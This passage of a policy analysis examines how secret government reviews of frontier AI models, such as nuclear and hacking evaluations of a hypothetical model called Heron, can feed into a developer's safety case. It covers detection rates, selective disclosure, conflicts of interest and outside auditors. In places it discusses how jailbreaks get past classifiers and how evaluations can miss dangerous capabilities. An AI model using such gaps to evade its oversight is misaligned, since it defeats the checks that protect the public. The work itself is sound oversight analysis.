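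It also matters whether Heron's safeguards were on during testing. If the testers switched them off and still found nothing, Halyard can start to build an inability argument, which would hold even if somebody found a jailbreak or stole the weights. If the safeguards were on, Halyard must also argue that they will stay on and that attackers will rarely get round them. It would also need to account for customers with special access. Anthropic, for example, lets some vetted organisations use models without its real-time classifiers, and a verdict on the guarded model would not cover that use.

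The word "serious" is also ambiguous. A weapons scientist might use it to mean that Heron revealed Restricted Data, while Halyard's board takes it to mean any noticeable increase in somebody's chance of building a bomb. A model that arranged public facts into a helpful plan for a government's weapons programme could pass by the scientist's standard and fail by the board's. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) includes this inconsistency in a checklist for developers, with the example of a case in which "uplift" has a stricter meaning in the upper claims than in the claims below them.

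Barrett and colleagues recommend that outsiders search a safety case for "defeaters", meaning reasons to doubt some part of it. Developers who build a case for their own product want it to succeed, and may unknowingly choose tests that the product is likely to pass. The researchers cite a missile defence system in which outside reviewers, who had no strong wish to confirm that it was safe, discovered a risk of accidental launch.

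An outsider can think of a defeater for the nuclear line, such as that the testers were poor at drawing out Heron's abilities, but can't investigate it. Under the method that Barrett and colleagues use, a claim with an unresolved doubt counts as unsupported, and so does every claim above it. C0, the top claim, is therefore unsupported for a reader without a clearance, however good the other four rows are. A cleared reader who saw the test logs might settle the doubt quickly. The two readers can reasonably disagree about the safety case, and the cleared reader isn't allowed to explain why.

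The agency's line has no expiry date either. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers treat a safety case as something to produce at release, whereas engineers in older industries maintain it from the start of design until the product is retired. Bloomfield and colleagues split their top claim into "OK initially" and "OK future" for a similar reason. Heron will change constantly as Halyard retrains its filters, connects it to new tools and perhaps lets customers train their own versions.

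Anthropic set rules for such changes in its 2025 report. It promised to reassess its safeguards at least once a year, to investigate and act within 30 days if it learned of something that materially weakened its argument, and to go through the whole list again before offering a new form of access. It has since moved to broader risk reports, which it expects to publish every three to six months. A developer can also carry protections over from one model to the next, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. Halyard would find it harder to carry over the nuclear verdict, because its engineers don't know why the agency was satisfied and so can't tell which updates would change its mind.

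The last weakness is that a change approved in one branch of the safety case can affect another. Anthropic tested a quick repair that trained its classifiers on variations of known jailbreaks. The success rate of later attacks fell from 11 per cent to 0.53 per cent, but false alarms on one set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9 to 21.5 per cent. If Halyard made a similar change, biologists would complain, and it might exempt reputable universities from its filters. Its biological reviewers could sensibly approve the exemption. But if it switched off every filter, the universities' physics departments would also get a version of Heron that the nuclear agency had never considered.

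Some dangers may fall outside every review. For example, Heron might help a gang hack into the inventory system of a plutonium store. The nuclear reviewers may be looking only for bomb design, and the NSA's benchmark may treat the break-in as ordinary hacking. Barrett and colleagues tell developers to check that the assumptions in separate safety cases are compatible. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting cases up because the developer loses sight of the whole system. Halyard wrote C5 to deal with this problem, but Halyard can't compare its assumptions with those of a reviewer who won't reveal them.

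### What a bare verdict is worth

Even with all these faults, the agency's line is evidence. How much it should reassure anyone depends on three numbers: the chance of serious uplift before the review (s), the chance that reviewers would detect it if it existed (d), and the chance that they would raise a false alarm if it didn't (f). By Bayes' rule, the chance of serious uplift after a clean verdict is

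s(1 − d) / [s(1 − d) + (1 − s)(1 − f)].

Suppose s is 10 per cent, d is 80 per cent and f is 10 per cent. Out of 1,000 models like Heron, 100 would give serious uplift, and reviewers would miss 20 of them. They would correctly clear 810 of the other 900. So 20 of the 830 clean verdicts would be wrong, and a clean verdict would lower the chance of serious uplift from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent.

That is a useful reduction, but Halyard's readers don't know the detection rate. The table keeps the other two numbers fixed.

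| Chance that reviewers detect serious uplift | Chance of serious uplift after a clean verdict |
|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% |
| 30% | 8.0% |
| 80% | 2.4% |
| 95% | 0.6% |

If readers know only that the detection rate is between 30 and 95 per cent, the probability that a model is dangerous despite a clean verdict could be anywhere from 8.0 to 0.6 per cent. At a detection rate of 10 per cent the verdict would be worthless, because reviewers would be as likely to flag a harmless model as a dangerous one. The false-alarm rate matters much less. If the detection rate is 80 per cent, raising the false-alarm rate from zero to 30 per cent increases the probability only from 2.2 to 3.1 per cent. An agency that wants its clean verdicts to be more informative should therefore start by explaining how likely it was to find a problem.

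This uncertainty affects Halyard's confidence in C0. Suppose Halyard is 99 per cent confident in each of C2 to C5, that the claims are independent, and that C1 is true whenever Heron gives no serious nuclear uplift. Its confidence in C0 is then 0.99^4 multiplied by its confidence in C1, which gives 88 per cent if the reviewers detect 30 per cent of problems and just over 95 per cent if they detect 95 per cent. A board that required 95 per cent confidence in C0 could approve the release only if the reviewers detected at least about 91 per cent of problems.

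Such targets are hard to meet even without secrets. Barrett and colleagues found that 95 per cent confidence in a seven-component fragment of the 2024 cyber template required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each component. They doubt that developers can often reach such figures honestly, and the same doubt applies to Halyard's 99 per cent figures.

The verdict is weaker still because the agency may have tested a different version of Heron. If there is a one-in-five chance that the version it tested was too different to be informative, the chance of serious uplift is 0.8 × 2.4 + 0.2 × 10, or about 3.9 per cent.

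### When only clean verdicts come out

If an agency announces only its clean verdicts and everyone knows that it tests every model, people can infer that it flagged any model it doesn't mention. Of the 1,000 models, it would flag 80 dangerous ones and 90 harmless ones, so a model it didn't mention would have a 47 per cent chance of giving serious uplift.

If the agency tests only half the models and doesn't reveal which, a developer's silence is much harder to interpret. The models with silent developers would include the 500 untested ones, 50 of them dangerous, and another 85 that the agency had flagged, 40 of them dangerous. A model in this group has a 15 per cent chance of being dangerous (90 out of 585), which is only somewhat higher than before the review. A developer with a bad result could therefore stay silent and pass for one whose model was never tested.

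Clean verdicts also become less convincing if somebody can choose which ones to announce. Suppose Halyard could arrange three independent reviews and announce only the clean ones. A dangerous Heron would get at least one clean result 49 per cent of the time (1 − 0.8^3), and a harmless Heron almost always would. Readers who saw one clean verdict and knew about the arrangement should put the chance of serious uplift at 5.1 per cent, about twice the figure for a single review.

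A long record of success doesn't help either. The public never sees the models an agency flagged, so twenty clean announcements in a row look the same whether the agency reviews models well or barely looks at them. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists objects to accepting AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on the basis of "institutional faith." If an agency publishes only its clean verdicts, the public has little else to rely on.

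### A verdict with its terms attached

The cheapest repair is for the agency to state the terms of its verdict. This is what it might write about Heron:

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Scope | Help with designing a nuclear weapon, for small groups and for governments; theft of material and hacking excluded |
| Version | The weights received on 3 April, with a hash that Halyard can compare with the release version |
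| Safeguards | Off |
| Method class | Questioning by weapons specialists and AI engineers for about 300 hours, with classified reference answers |
| Meaning of "no serious concern" | No answer that would save a competent team more than a month's work |
| Confidence | Reviewers would detect serious uplift 70 to 90 per cent of the time |
| Expiry | Six months, or sooner if anybody trains the weights further |

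The definition of "serious" might have to be vaguer than this, since the agency may not want to reveal how it measures progress on a bomb. The other entries disclose little about weapons. As the detection rate rises from 70 to 90 per cent, the chance of serious uplift after a clean verdict falls from 3.6 to 1.2 per cent, a much narrower range than before.

The agency would need some basis for its detection rate. Inside its own network, it could train copies of an open-weight model on a few secret facts and count how many of its review teams found them. The result would be rough, because planted facts may be easier to find than abilities that a model developed by itself, but it would be better than a guess.

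At the stated detection rates, Halyard's confidence in C0 is between about 93 and 95 per cent, just short of its board's target. Halyard could strengthen C1 with a second argument that doesn't rely on the verdict. Barrett and colleagues suggest that confidence might improve where several different arguments support the same claim, since the claim would lose its support only if all of them failed.

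A filter on nuclear conversations, like the one Anthropic runs, could provide the second argument. If Halyard blocked the conversations its filter flagged, and the filter missed one serious attempt in five, C1 would fail only when Heron gave serious uplift and the filter also missed the attempt. The doubt about C1 would drop to between 0.2 and 0.7 per cent, and confidence in C0 would rise above 95 per cent. This assumes the two failures are independent. If the same specialists wrote the test questions and the list behind the filter, a subject they overlooked would be missing from both.

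### Modules and their interfaces

Engineers often divide large safety cases into modules. Each team argues for its own part and gives the other teams an interface, which lists what the module establishes and what assumptions it rests on. The other teams can rely on this list without reading the argument behind it, so the method suits secret evidence well. Halyard needs to know that the agency assumed nobody would train the weights further, but not why the agency thinks Heron is safe. The scope, version and expiry entries in the Heron statement are the start of such an interface.

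Bloomfield and colleagues suggest assigning each claim and piece of evidence to the organisation responsible for it, and marking the boundaries between organisations on the safety case diagram. If Halyard did this, it would see that the nuclear agency was responsible for claims about bomb design, the NSA for claims about hacking, and nobody for claims about the computers at a plutonium store. Most gaps between reviewers should be visible even if the diagram is unclassified.

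Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, let safety and security teams work separately, with their own experts and methods, but require them to exchange information about risk at set points. Their framework includes steps for restricting what the teams share and links related findings so that a change to one prompts a review of the others. In Halyard's case, an exemption for universities would prompt a message to every reviewer whose module assumed that the filters were on. The nuclear agency could reply "no effect" or "retest" without giving its reasons.

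This only works if the messages are quick. Johnson and Kelly point out that several major security patches may arrive before a team can redo its analysis. An AI company's filters can change even faster. Anthropic reported that it could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in an hour or two. The agency would have to say in advance which kinds of change don't need its attention.

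### Annexes and cleared colleagues

An interface lets Halyard use the nuclear module but doesn't let anyone challenge it. To make that possible, the agency could put its full argument in a classified annex. Bloomfield and colleagues note that developers can issue a case at different levels of detail for different audiences. The public version might break C1 into claims about Heron's knowledge, the quality of the testing and the match between versions, and give evidence only for the last. The annex would list the same claims in the same order with all the evidence, so that a cleared reader could check that the public version followed from the secret one.

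The annex has to contain an argument. A thousand pages of transcripts with "no serious concern" on the cover would give cleared readers little more to check than the verdict alone. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for cases that people complete as a formality, and secrecy makes this practice easier to hide.

Someone also has to read the annex for the decision-makers. Halyard could include a cleared member on its safety review team who has access to the nuclear agency's annex and everything in the other four rows. That member could look for defeaters in C1, confirm that the version matched, and check whether the university exemption contradicts anything in the annex. Johnson and Kelly doubt that a specialist in one field can judge effects in another without help, so it would be a mistake to hire a weapons physicist and show them only the nuclear file.

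The member would sometimes have to tell the team that C1 was unsupported and refuse to explain why. That is awkward, but the team can act on it if it has agreed beforehand that an unexplained objection stops the release until the agency responds. Without such a rule, the team would probably give in to commercial pressure, because the member couldn't defend the objection. The agency would also have to accept that a company employee needs to know what is in the annex, and it might well refuse if the annex covers bomb design. A government official could then fill the role, though Halyard might not want one in a meeting about its unreleased products.

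### The case for separate review

Many practitioners would leave the nuclear verdict out of the safety case. The agency would do its own review and give a plain yes or no. Halyard would argue publicly about chemistry, biology and hacking, and would release Heron only if its own case succeeded and the agency had no objection. Halyard wouldn't need annexes, interfaces or cleared colleagues, and it wouldn't have to pretend it could defend a claim it isn't allowed to understand.

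This arrangement has precedent. Feakins and colleagues note that engineers have traditionally kept safety cases and security cases apart, and expect the idea of a "national security safety case" to surprise safety engineers. Johnson and Kelly report that, as of 2019, no combined method had been widely adopted. They add that safety engineers value openness and mostly worry about accidents, while security specialists face intelligent opponents and regard hiding information as a legitimate defence. Security teams also tend to be smaller, so joint meetings take up more of their time.

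Separate review is also better for secrecy. Johnson and Kelly warn that a transparent safety argument can give attackers "a clear blueprint" of a system's weaknesses. An annex that explains which steps towards a bomb Heron can't help with would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service, and each additional reader could leak it.

These are good reasons not to merge the reviews, but weaker objections to attaching terms to a verdict. Halyard still has to combine the agency's yes with everything else it knows when it decides on a release. If it does so informally, the questions about version, safeguards and expiry remain unanswered. Bloomfield and colleagues began from the observation that a system isn't safe if it isn't secure. A security measure can also interfere with safety, and two bodies that never communicate will miss both problems.

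Johnson and Kelly's compromise seems the best option. The agency would keep its evidence and methods secret, and Halyard would get a short statement of terms and a way to ask whether a change matters. The annex and the cleared colleague are harder to justify for every release because they expose secrets to more people and take up scarce staff. They would be justified for a model like Heron if the statement of terms left the decision close, or if the agency's testers disagreed.

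## Conflicts of interest and outside checks

An agency might give Halyard a careful statement of terms and still have its own reasons to clear Heron or hold it back. The American agencies that review models also help set the standards they apply, use AI in their own work, and belong to a government that buys from the companies it tests. There is no public evidence that an official has changed a verdict for any of these reasons. But someone reading a secret verdict can't rule it out, so they have less reason to trust the verdict, even if everyone involved is honest.

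Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how much less. In the Heron example, a clean verdict cut the chance of serious uplift from 10 per cent to 2.4 per cent, with reviewers who detected 80 per cent of real problems and raised false alarms on 10 per cent of harmless models. Suppose senior officials quietly clear a quarter of the models their testers flag. The effective detection rate falls to 60 per cent and the false-alarm rate to 7.5 per cent, so the chance of serious uplift after a clean verdict becomes

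(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.925) ≈ 4.6 per cent.

That is nearly double the original figure, and outsiders would have no way to tell these officials from honest but mediocre testers.

### Setting the threshold and applying it

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director sets the secret threshold for hacking ability and probably also decides which models pass it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that this leaves nobody with the relevant expertise to catch the director's errors.

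The Food and Drug Administration also both writes standards and applies them to particular drugs, but its standards are public. If the NSA's director lowered the threshold to catch a particular model, only a small group of officials would know.

The director also has something to gain from a low threshold. The order invites developers to give the government up to 30 days with any covered model, so covering more models could give the NSA the additional access it wants. Advocacy groups raised the issue of priority access in the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), which they sent to President Trump on 9 September. A director who wanted to help a favoured supplier would instead have an incentive to set a high threshold. The officials the director must consult could object in either case, but they all work for the same President.

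### Agencies that use what they test

The NSA protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones. If its testers find that Heron can take over a telephone company's computers, they have found both a danger and a tool their colleagues would like to have. The government handles this dilemma for single software flaws through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which agencies argue over whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it for spying. No equivalent process for a whole model is publicly known.

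Trump signed the order on testing on 2 June 2026 and NSPM-11, a directive on using AI, three days later. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, NSPM-11 tells national security agencies to adopt AI faster, bring in the most advanced models from several vendors, build high-security computing centres and update the policy on autonomous weapons. Within a week, Trump had therefore told the same agencies to look for dangers in the most advanced models and to start using them sooner.

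It is hard to predict which way this would bias a verdict. An agency that wants a model for itself may still want to keep it from foreign governments, and delaying the public release would extend the agency's nearly exclusive use. The cryptography episode is the best available test. The NSA reads foreign messages, so it stood to gain from keeping quiet about new ways to attack encryption. To its credit, it publicly urged the owners of national security systems to upgrade at once. But three companies already knew about the research, so silence might not have worked for long, and the NSA has reportedly also proposed getting the first look at future findings.

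### Buying from the companies under test

In May 2026 the Department of War, which includes the NSA, announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to run their products on its classified networks. The White House's summary doesn't name the companies, but they almost certainly include some whose models the government tests, because so few American companies build frontier models.

Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, writes in his and Horowitz's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that the United States is among the largest customers of a technology that it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". A government that depends on AI companies in this way has a reason to keep them financially healthy, and delaying a release costs them money.

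Two things weaken this conflict. A finding that criminals could misuse Heron wouldn't stop the military from running its own copy on a closed network, so the testers wouldn't be depriving their colleagues of anything. The directive also requires several vendors, which makes it easier to report an unfavorable finding to any one of them.

In its dispute with Anthropic, the government used its buying power against a company. When Anthropic refused to drop its limits on military use of Claude, the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and turned to other companies. The June directive then required agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit the government's use of their technology. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks in his half of the article how the country benefits from losing the technology of one of the world's leading AI companies.

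The US government tests Anthropic's models, and earlier in 2026 it also blocked the company from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Stan (2026), *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*. Claude Mythos was good enough at hacking that the government could have had security reasons for the block, rather than a grudge against Anthropic. But a customer who suspected a grudge could not check the test results, and other developers may have concluded that it is unwise to dispute an agency's findings while bidding for its contracts.

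The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that some of the biggest personal gifts to MAGA Inc., a political committee that supports President Trump, came in 2025 from people who run or invest in AI companies. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife gave $25 million. Nothing suggests that any donation affected a test.

CAISSI, the civilian testing office formerly called CAISI, might have balanced the security agencies, but it too is moving closer to the President. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISSI's staff to report informally to one of its own offices. In ABC News' version of the story, critics worry that someone could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to please the industry. Others expect the move to bring the office more prominence and perhaps more money, which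 it needs.

### The case for using them anyway

The usual reply is that nobody else can do the work. The law restricts who may hold Restricted Data, the people who understand bomb design mostly work for the NNSA's laboratories, and only an approved network can store the questions. An independent reviewer without this access and expertise would be impartial but would often make mistakes.

The Heron numbers support this reply. The chance of serious uplift would be 8.0 per cent after a clean verdict from an impartial amateur who detected 30 per cent of problems, but 4.6 per cent after one from the experts whose superiors suppress a quarter of their findings. Given only these two choices, Halyard's customers should prefer the compromised experts.

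The reply is strongest for nuclear weapons, where impartial experts without clearances can contribute least. In biology and hacking, SecureBio and UK AISI have found serious problems using mostly unclassified knowledge. The reply also justifies less than its supporters suggest, because expertise is a reason for the NNSA and the NSA to question a model and grade its answers, but a much weaker reason for the same agency to set the passing score in secret or decide what the public learns about the result.

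### A compromised standard

NIST has published the NSA's work under its own name before. In 2006 it published a standard with four approved methods for generating the random numbers that encryption depends on. The NSA had promoted one of these methods, Dual_EC_DRBG, which keeps a secret number s and uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. At each step it outputs most of the digits of the x-coordinate of sQ, then replaces s with the x-coordinate of sP.

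Suppose someone knows a number d for which P = dQ. They see the output, guess the few missing digits (about 65,000 possibilities) and recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP,

whose x-coordinate is the next secret number. From then on they can predict everything the generator produces, and so read messages that rely on it. Whoever chose P and Q could have kept d.

In 2007, two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard, could have a back door, because whoever chose its constants could have kept a secret number that makes its output predictable. In 2013, newspapers reported, from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had deliberately weakened the standard. The NSA has never publicly admitted keeping the secret number. NIST quickly advised people to stop using the generator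 and later removed it from the standard. In 2014, NIST's outside advisers told it to hire enough cryptographers to be able to reject the NSA's advice.

NIST suffered much of the damage because its reputation had persuaded people to trust the method. Executive Order 14409 puts NIST's director in a similar position, since he has a say in the design of the NSA's hacking benchmark but no part in the decision that follows.

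### Huawei's evaluation centre

Britain's experience with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, is more encouraging. In 2010 the company opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre in Banbury, where staff with high-level British clearances looked for weaknesses in equipment bound for British networks. Huawei paid the staff, an arrangement that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee criticised in 2013. The government responded by creating an oversight board. A senior GCHQ official chaired the board at first, and the head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre chaired it after 2016. An accounting firm checked each year that the centre was independent of Huawei's headquarters.

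The board reported each year on how much assurance it could give. Until 2017 it was broadly satisfied. In 2018 it said it could give "only limited assurance", and in 2019 it described serious faults in Huawei's software engineering. It also reported that the centre still couldn't be sure that the source code it inspected matched the software running in British networks. Halyard has the same problem with versions of Heron.

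So an intelligence agency can publish its level of confidence, lower it when the evidence gets worse, and explain roughly why without publishing the underlying flaws. But GCHQ had an easier task than the NSA would, because it had less reason to protect Huawei than the Department of War has to protect its own suppliers. A yearly report would also be too slow for AI models. The board only had an advisory role, and when ministers banned new Huawei equipment from 5G networks in 2020, the immediate cause was American sanctions on Huawei's chip supply.

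### AI Now's argument about thresholds

Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute raise a broader concern than conflicts of interest within particular agencies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), they argue that treating AI as a national security matter lowers the standard of safety.

Khlaaf and West start from safety limits in older industries. The American nuclear regulator, for example, uses a benchmark of one core-damaging accident in 10,000 years of a reactor's operation. Society settled on limits like this over decades, and a designer can't escape them by arguing that the reactor would be useful. AI has no agreed limit. Khlaaf and West say that AI companies and safety organisations have instead introduced standards shaped by a supposed arms race and speculative catastrophes, and have replaced established engineering methods with vaguer ones.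 They call this "safety revisionism" and expect it to lead to military systems using models that would fail the tests the armed forces apply to other equipment, which would make the country less secure.

The mechanism is plausible because if officials believe a rival is 90 days behind, each month of testing seems to use up a third of the lead, and they will accept risks they would otherwise refuse. This may be why the White House cut the government's access period from 90 days in the May draft to 30 in the signed order.

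The best reply is that the same way of thinking led to stricter treatment of misuse in 2026. No civilian regulator in the United States could make a developer wait while testers examined a model's hacking skills, but security officials set up a review before release, made Anthropic suspend access to a model and reportedly rejected several others. Reactor-style limits would also be hard to apply, because engineers calculate them from long records of pump and valve failures, and no such record exists for terrorists' use of chatbots.

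Nguyen defends the June directive on related grounds, saying it requires both speed and safeguards. Its standard requires AI to work reliably, hold up in unexpected conditions, follow the commander's intent and remain controllable. But he also points out that the new approach brings testing in-house. An agency in a hurry to use a system would therefore have a large part in deciding whether that system meets the standard.

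Khlaaf and West are more persuasive about models the government wants to use than about models it wants to keep from criminals. Officials may well be too strict about the second kind. Khlaaf and West's demand for limits that the public can debate is sound in both cases. Congress would not need to see the test questions to discuss how large an increase in the chance of a successful attack is tolerable.

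### Research centres as assessors

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed putting an outside assessor between the developers and the NSA. The Department of War would appoint some of its federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit organisations that work for the government under long-term agreements. The proposal names four:

- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
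- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute

These centres already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from AI companies. Cleared agencies would still make the final decision. The government approves commercial cloud services in much the same way, with an outside assessor examining the service and an agency authorising it. Under the proposal, NIST would also consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for the trusted partners that get early access to covered models.

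Using federally funded research centres would guard well against the developers' influence, but much less well against the agencies'. The centres depend on government contracts, and the NSA itself sponsors the one at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so its scientists would be checking the judgement of the agency that pays them. The same arrangement already exists for nuclear weapons. Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia are also federally funded research centres, and they are not independent of the NNSA.

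The proposal would be stronger if a centre with a different sponsor did the checking and sent any disagreement in writing to Congress as well as to the NSA. The director could still overrule the centre, but Congress would have a record of the disagreement. The check would take time out of a 30-day review, though the centre could save some of it by examining the benchmark before any model arrived.

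### Congress

Congress can demand documents and withhold money, but it divides oversight among committees. The intelligence committees oversee the NSA, the armed services committees oversee the Department of War and the NNSA's weapons work, and other committees oversee NIST. If all three agencies' tests miss the same danger, as Halyard fears with the plutonium store, no single committee is responsible for noticing.

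Most members also couldn't judge a test transcript, but they don't need to. They could learn a good deal from a short classified list of the models tested, with the dates, version, verdict, any dissent among the testers and any change to the threshold. If a company with a large military contract kept getting its verdicts in three days while others waited thirty, members could see that from the list. Committee staff could then ask the NSA's inspector general, who reports to Congress as well as to the agency, to examine a few cases in full.

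Nguyen and Horowitz both want a larger role for Congress. Nguyen wants it to write the directive's accountability rules into the yearly defence and intelligence bills and to fund independent evaluation. Horowitz is less confident that this would be enough. He describes a breakdown of trust between the White House and Congress over AI, and growing concern that parts of the administration may not feel bound by rules that Congress sets.

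### Auditors under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers in the two-page text:

1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks
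2. an internal team that checks whether the controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord creates no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. Microsoft, which lets CAISSI test its models, isn't among the six.

The auditors would examine the companies but would have no authority over the NSA or the NNSA. Without clearances, they couldn't read a classified assessment. They would report to a company's board and have no stated duty to inform the public.

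Outside auditors could still make a secret verdict more useful, even if they know nothing about bombs. They could confirm that Halyard sent the agency the same version of Heron that it later released, and that it announced every verdict it received. The second check would largely solve the problem of companies publishing only clean results.

The people who would do this work are worried about its quality. Avani Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who audits the auditors. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), another auditor wants rules to stop careless firms from undercutting careful ones. The problem is real, because a company that chooses and pays its auditor can choose a lenient one. Both auditors also work for established firms that would probably benefit from such rules. After the Enron accounting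 scandal, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies, but the accord provides for no such inspections.

The companies' existing arrangements have similar weaknesses. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's way of allowing outside evaluations will produce meaningful oversight. Even a conscientious auditor may struggle, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*

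### The task force and its deadlines

On 4 October, Trump put his Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a new AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. Its other leaders are Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, and is supposed to consult consumers, religious organisations, AI companies and others, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026).

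The White House's AI task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its approach is to use existing law to make companies behave responsibly, according to Gold (2026), *The national intelligence chief steering AI*. On 9 October, it said that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

The accord had no dates until the task force met the six companies on 3 December. These are the commitments from that meeting, as listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and the task force's own deadline.

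| Date | Who | Commitment |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Each company | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Each company | Hire an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Each company | Announce a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Each company | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Each company | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |
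| About early February 2027 | Task force | Report on AI's risks and opportunities |

The last date is an estimate. AFP's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the group would have 120 days, which would end on 1 February if counted from Clayton's appointment.

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they must have any standards to audit against, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The wording on boards is also soft, since the companies only "will aim to" hold the meeting, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. As of early November, the administration hadn't said how it would monitor whether the companies keep their promises.

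Clayton is a good choice for supervising auditors because he used to chair the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the board that inspects company auditors. But his task force can't serve as an outside check on classified review. He coordinates the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, and Michael represents the Pentagon, which is the NSA's parent department and the companies' customer. Ferguson's commission is the main exception because it can sue a company that deceives consumers about safety, though it would have trouble proving deception if the evidence were secret.

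### Tests by a second government

UK AISI has its own experts, publishes some of its findings and doesn't work for the Pentagon. Its access to American models depends partly on the American government, as became clear in September 2026.

Anthropic did not give the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. According to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026), this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government test new models before the companies shared them with the British. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

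Koopman (2026), *White House tells AI giants to hold models back*, covered the request the next morning in City AM, a London newspaper. A senior American official said Washington wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before allies got the models, "because they're American companies", and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic said that only American organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 at first, and that it was working with the government to include international partners as quickly as possible. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the gap but said his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

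On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then said the institute would keep its early access, as Stan (2026) reported in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*. Anthropic has since resumed sharing with UK AISI, which tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.1 is the only model the institute is publicly known to have missed.

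The official's reason was legitimate. If a model can break into networks, it makes sense for American agencies to fix their own before more people get access to it, and having the British test second does little harm if they still have enough time before release. But a government that can delay the British test can also block it, and might be most tempted to do so when it expects an embarrassing result.

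How much a second test adds depends on whether it catches different mistakes. Suppose British testers detect 60 per cent of serious problems, compared with the Americans' 80 per cent, and have the same 10 per cent false-alarm rate. If the two teams' errors are independent, both miss a dangerous model only 8 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.4). After two clean verdicts, the chance that Heron gives serious uplift is

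(0.1 × 0.08) / (0.1 × 0.08 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 1.1 per cent,

less than half the 2.4 per cent after one. But if the British catch only a quarter of the problems that the Americans miss, because they ask similar questions, the figure is 2.0 per cent and the second test has added little.

Hacking and biology are the best subjects for a second test, since UK AISI writes many of its own tasks. Britain also has its own nuclear weapons designers, and a 1958 treaty lets it exchange secret design information with the United States. That makes a British nuclear check legally possible but less independent, because the two countries' experts have shared information for decades. French designers, who developed their country's weapons largely on their own, would probably repeat fewer American mistakes. But the US government was reluctant to let companies share a model even with Britain, and would probably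 object more strongly to sharing one with France.
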